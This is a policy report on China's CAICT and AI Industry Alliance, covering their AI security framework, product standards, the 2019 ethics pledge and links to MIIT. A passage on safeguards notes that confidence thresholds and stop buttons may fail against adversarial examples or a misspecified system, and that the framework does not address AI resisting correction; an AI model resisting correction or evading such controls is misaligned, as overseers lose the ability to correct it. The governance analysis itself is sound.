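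The six goals are lawful use, reliable and controllable functions, trustworthy data, fair decisions, explainable behaviour and traceable incidents. To reach them, a company would build up five levels of capability, which CAICT adapted from a 2015 cybersecurity model by Robert M. Lee:

1. Secure design of the system itself.
2. Fixed defences around it, such as detectors for adversarial examples.
3. Active defence by specialists who monitor the system and respond to incidents.
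4. Intelligence about new threats.
5. Legal action against attackers.

Each level costs more and returns less than the one before. CAICT acknowledged that existing technology could support only the first two, so the upper levels were more a research programme than a guide for companies.

CAICT warned that a designer might give an algorithm the wrong objective, so that it harmed its surroundings while carrying out its task. This can happen without an attacker or a malicious user, and it is close to what AI safety researchers call a misspecified objective. The goal of controllable functions also requires a system to stay under a human operator's control at all times, a meaning that "controllable" did not have in the translated parts of the 2018 paper.

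CAICT proposed practical safeguards. A system could hand decisions back to a person when its confidence fell below a set threshold, and a self-driving car could pull over or have a button that stops it. But confidence is a poor guide against adversarial examples, which by CAICT's own definition produce wrong answers with high confidence. CAICT added other protections, such as comparing several sensors, but these too suit a car better than a system with the wrong objective, which may work exactly as designed and give its operator no reason to step in. The framework does not address AI that might resist correction.

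Explainability had moved from a general worry to a formal goal, but CAICT found no quantitative way to measure it. Assessors still relied on human judgment of whether a system's reasoning was clear. This was a serious gap in a plan that depended on testing, because two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same product and neither could prove the other wrong.

The companies that helped write the framework also appear in it as suppliers. CAICT recommended testing tools from Baidu and RealAI, and credited 360 with finding 24 of the 37 publicly listed vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, Google's software for building AI models. These companies had expertise, but they also stood to gain if others followed the advice.

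CAICT was still using the framework in 2022, when it reprinted the four-part design in its AI white paper. It also proposed sorting AI systems by autonomy into those that assist people, those that share the work with them and those that act alone, with three grades of risk in each group. CAICT criticised existing laws and policies for lacking a usable grading method, but it set no thresholds of its own.

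## Tests, standards and the ethics pledge, 2017 to 2020

Product testing was the alliance's first technical work. On 23 October 2017 it held a workshop on how to benchmark AI chips. Wang's list of events for the next three months includes two workshops on smart speakers, two on AI security products, and one each on platforms for speech, computing and computer vision. ("Security products" could mean products that protect AI or products that use AI to protect something else, and the list does not settle which.)

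### From a workshop to a standard

Smart speakers are the best-documented case. Any company can call its speaker intelligent, so comparing them fairly requires agreement on what to measure and under what conditions, such as the user's distance from the device. The alliance held its first workshop on these questions on 27 October and a second, on the evaluation specification, on 28 November.

By June 2019 the specification had become the first part of an "intelligent classification index system" for AI. *Standardization on AI and Big in China* (Zhang, 2019), a presentation in Denmark by a CAICT researcher, lists Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, JD.com and Xiaomi among the companies that contributed to it. The specification was meant to grade how intelligent a speaker was, so a company could use a high grade in its marketing. Zhang placed this kind of work on the first of four levels.

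| Level | Body | AI work listed in June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | AIIA | Test methods and guidelines, open-source tools |
| Industry | China Communications Standards Association | Smart speakers, AI in telecoms, speech, computer vision, data sets |
| National | National standards system | Standards framework, terminology |
| International | ITU | AI in telecoms, multimedia and health |

Zhang argued for starting with the alliance because its procedure was faster and only its members had to agree. CAICT had already run a "trusted cloud" scheme for six years, and Zhang credited it with building consumers' trust and letting vendors show what they could do.

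Smart speakers appear in both the alliance and the industry standards, but Zhang described the work as ongoing and gave no scores or pass marks. Work on big data software was further along. CAICT and its partners had produced 32 alliance standards since 2014 and 16 industry standards since 2015, and had taken two more to the ITU. Zhang's chart shows tests of big data products rising from 5 in 2015 to 76 in 2018. CAICT could therefore expect the same method to work for AI.

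The companies whose products CAICT would test also helped write the tests. They knew the technology best, but they had an interest in tests that suited their products. In computer vision, the contributors included the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face-recognition companies Yitu and CloudWalk. The six specifications in this field covered subjects such as face-recognition gates, face-capture cameras and the detection of human figures by home cameras. Their titles refer to technical requirements, functions and test methods, and none mentions privacy or limits on use.

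### Machine learning for 5G networks

CAICT's telecoms and AI work overlapped most directly at the ITU, in a focus group on machine learning for future networks, including 5G. Focus groups prepare material for the ITU's permanent study groups, which write the standards. The alliance held its planning meeting for this group on 13 December 2017, the same day that its own telecoms project group met. The ITU focus group met from 29 January to 3 February 2018.

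Wang argued that telecoms operators needed AI because their networks had become too complex to manage by hand. One fault can set off alarms in several parts of a network, and machine learning can connect the alarms and find the one that started the rest. It can also use changes in a laser's optical readings to predict when the laser will fail, and forecast traffic so that the network can adjust. China Telecom was already using machine learning to predict the load on its data centres, move work between servers and switch idle ones to low power. Wang put the saving at $80 per server per year.

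As a telecoms academy, CAICT understood these problems well, but its contribution at the ITU is harder to establish. Zhang cited two ITU standards and a new ITU working group for blockchain, but for AI listed only the groups on networks, multimedia and health, without naming a CAICT chair, proposal or finished standard.

### CESI and the national standards guide

CESI, the other MIIT institute, led the work on national AI standards. It compiled the AI Standardization White Paper of January 2018 under the guidance of the Standardization Administration of China. MIIT's science and technology department also guided the research behind it, according to CESI (2018). Thirty organisations wrote the paper, including Huawei, Baidu, Tencent, China Telecom and the Chinese arms of IBM and Intel, but CAICT was not one of them.

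The AI Security Standardization White Paper of October 2019 names 29 institutions as authors, with CESI first, and CAICT is again not among them. A working group of TC260, the information security committee, prepared the paper. TC260 formally released it on 27 December 2019, according to SESEC (2020), a European project that follows Chinese standards. CAICT's experts sat on TC260 working groups, so they may have commented on drafts.

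The two institutes also differed on the dangers of AI. In the safety chapter that DigiChina translated from the 2018 paper, CESI and its partners warned that an AI system needs no further instructions once started, and that its decisions may have consequences its designers did not foresee. They wanted a system's design goals to match the interests and morals of most people. Eight months later, CAICT attributed the risks mainly to immature technology and malicious users. CESI and its partners also warned that government departments might misuse personal data, while CAICT proposed limits mostly on companies.

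CESI and its partners (2019) concentrated on the security of AI itself, whereas CAICT's 2018 scheme had also included the use of AI for security. On autonomy, CESI and its partners went further than CAICT, raising the possibility that an algorithm could improve itself.

On 27 July 2020 five state bodies, including MIIT, issued the Standardization Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020). The five bodies wanted preliminary research on more than 20 key standards by 2021, and an initial system of standards and a platform for testing and verifying them by 2023. The Chinese text credits neither CAICT nor CESI, but its structure closely resembles the one CESI published in 2018.

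| CESI's white paper, January 2018 | National guide, July 2020 |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Foundations |
| Platforms and support | Supporting technologies and products; basic software and hardware platforms |
| Key technologies | General-purpose technologies; technologies for particular fields |
| Products and services | Products and services |
| Applications | Industry applications |
| Security and ethics | Security and ethics |

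The security part is even closer to CESI's work. In 2019 CESI and its partners had proposed six classes of AI security standards: foundations; data, algorithms and models; technologies and systems; management and services; testing and evaluation; and products and applications. The guide has the same six in the same order. This is good evidence that the drafters used CESI's work, though it does not prove that CESI drafted the guide. CAICT's six risk classes of 2018 do not match the guide as closely.

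The guide still left CAICT plenty to do. It covers national and industry standards as well as "group standards", which in China are those issued by associations and alliances. It also includes testing in most fields and names smart speakers among the products that might need security standards. It covers ethics only in a short passage, which gives priority to medicine, transport and emergency rescue. The government replaced the guide in June 2024. According to SESEC's *Landscape of AI Security Standards in China* (2025), the new edition's security topics include close versions of the earlier six, plus security labels and content identification.

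### The joint pledge

The alliance published its draft Joint Pledge on AI Industry Self-Discipline on 31 May 2019 and invited comments until 30 June. In DigiChina's translation, the draft has 18 articles in four chapters. The first four set general aims, such as respecting human dignity and avoiding harm. The next five state principles, another five describe what signatories should do, and the last four cover how the pledge applies.

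Article 5 would commit signatories to systems that people can supervise and "promptly" take over. A year and a half later, CAICT made the same kind of human control a goal of its AI Security Framework.

Article 6 is more demanding. Signatories would have to be able to describe, monitor and reproduce how a system reaches its decisions, and make its logic and results explainable, predictable, traceable and verifiable. Few companies using deep learning could have promised all of that in 2019. The article partly allows for this, since signatories are to improve transparency "continuously", but it sets no minimum.

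The remaining principles cover privacy, responsibility and inclusion. Companies would collect personal data only when lawful and necessary, with extra protection for minors. They would make clear who was responsible at each stage of a system's development and use, and the alliance encouraged them to develop insurance to spread the risks. They would also test algorithms repeatedly for discrimination by race, gender, nationality, age or religious belief.

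Under Article 10, signatories would carry out ethics reviews and gradually build a way for the industry to supervise itself. Under Article 11, they would make principles such as controllability, explainability and privacy more measurable and develop ways to assess them. This was the closest to CAICT's usual work, since it would make ethical promises testable in a laboratory.

No final text, adoption date or list of signatories is readily available, so it is unclear whether the alliance changed the draft after the comment period or whether any company signed it. In June 2019, DigiChina was unsure whether all the members would sign. Zhang counted 471 members that month, and the draft did not make signing a condition of membership.

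### A second set of principles

On 17 June 2019, while the pledge was still open for comment, a national expert committee published governance principles for "responsible AI". The Ministry of Science and Technology had set up the committee that year, according to *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020). The principles therefore came from the ministry in charge of carrying out the 2017 AI plan, while the pledge came from an alliance run largely by an MIIT institute.

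The two texts share much of their language. The committee wanted to ensure the "safety, reliability and controllability of AI", according to the English version from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), and the first of the committee's principles is that AI should be harmonious and human-friendly. The pledge begins with a similar "human-oriented" article. But the committee addressed everyone with a stake in AI and linked its principles to the UN's sustainable development goals. The alliance wrote commitments for organisations that build, sell or run AI systems, including practical steps such as ethics reviews and retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

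The committee's text seems to have had higher standing than the alliance's pledge. In their survey of Chinese work on AI ethics, Wu and colleagues discussed the principles of the committee, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Tencent, but not the pledge, even though DigiChina had called the draft pledge one of China's most prominent statements on AI ethics a year earlier. One survey is limited evidence, however.

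### Whether a voluntary pledge can work

The draft pledge contains no penalties, complaints procedure or duty to report, so a company could sign it and skip the ethics reviews without consequence. Signatories would promise to obey the law, which they must do anyway, and to accept "society's supervision", but the alliance did not specify who would supervise them or how. The alliance would also interpret the pledge, so it would be judging its own members.

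Part of the case for self-discipline is that the State Council had asked for it alongside enforcement, so the pledge did not have to replace the law. An alliance can also agree on a text faster than a legislature can and revise it as the technology changes, as Article 14 of the pledge provides. DigiChina thought the draft could give Chinese AI developers "an important common starting point". It also noted that terms such as "secure/safe and controllable" fitted the wider direction of Chinese digital policy, which would make the pledge easier to connect to later rules.

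Article 11 is the best answer to the pledge's lack of sanctions. If the alliance could measure explainability or fairness, it could write a test, and a ministry or a large customer could then require companies to pass it. A company that failed would lose sales. CAICT already worked this way with telecoms equipment.

There is little sign that this had begun when the draft appeared. Zhang's list of AI specifications, from less than three weeks later, includes tests for speakers, translation, speech synthesis and cameras. None of the titles refers to human takeover, explainability, privacy or discrimination.

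These qualities are also much harder to test than speech recognition. Wu and colleagues pointed out that researchers had not agreed on a definition of fairness and that some definitions conflict. Suppose a bank removes gender from the data its lending model uses, but the model still approves 60% of men and 40% of women. The model is fair if fairness means ignoring gender, but unfair if it means equal approval rates, so someone has to choose a definition before a laboratory can test for fairness. Explainability was no easier to test, as CAICT acknowledged in its 2020 framework.

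The objection therefore holds for the pledge as drafted. Self-discipline might have worked through tests that customers or regulators demanded, but in 2019 the alliance had tests only for product performance. It had promised to develop tests for ethics but had not yet done so.

### What reached MIIT

CAICT worked closely with MIIT on AI. Wang listed policy advice first among CAICT's AI work, and MIIT's cybersecurity bureau guided the AI Security Framework of 2020. According to New America's *Profile* (2018), senior CAICT leaders also presented the ministry's view of new technologies in articles and editorials. When a CAICT paper agrees with MIIT policy, either organization may therefore have influenced the other.

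There is less evidence that CAICT helped draft the MIIT action plan. The only source is the entry in CAICT's own catalogue, which does not identify any drafter, proposal or passage from CAICT. No independent record of a drafting role has been found.

The alliance had held four workshops, on chips, smart speakers and speech platforms, before MIIT issued the plan in December 2017. The plan set targets for chips and speech recognition and called for third-party testing. CAICT could have influenced it by passing on what it learned at the workshops. But the State Council had already called for AI test platforms in July, so MIIT and CAICT may have been following the same instructions.

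CAICT's role in carrying out the plan is clearer, because the alliance went on to develop the kind of tests MIIT had asked for. But no available document shows that MIIT formally assigned this work to CAICT or used a test result to decide whether the industry had met a target. It is also unclear whether CAICT had any part in MIIT's 2018 call for AI innovation projects. Zhang did not mention the call when describing CAICT's AI work the following June.

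### After 2020

Parts of the pledge reappeared in the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which CAICT wrote with JD Explore Academy, the research arm of the online retailer JD.com. The preface calls for AI that is controllable and reliable, transparent and explainable, protective of privacy, clear about responsibility, and diverse and tolerant. Articles 5 to 9 of the pledge cover the same subjects in the same order. The paper also recommends commercial AI insurance, an idea from Article 8. It adds technical methods such as federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. It urges caution in research on artificial general intelligence, a warier position than CAICT and the alliance had taken in December 2018.

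The alliance had grown to 1,439 members by February 2026 and had published 58 technical specifications in the previous year, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). It also released a second version of its AI Safety Benchmark, a system for testing large models. Yu Xiaohui, CAICT's president, said the alliance's aims for the year included stronger industry self-discipline and a national platform for testing and validation.

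By then the alliance also had a more formal route to MIIT. In April 2026 it agreed to work with the ministry's AI standards committee, MIIT/TC1, and a committee of the China Communications Standards Association, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026). The association's committee would collect and develop early proposals, and mature ones would become MIIT industry standards or association standards. MIIT/TC1 had already issued 23 standards and was preparing another 261. MIIT/TC1's secretary general, Wei Kai, also headed the alliance's general group.
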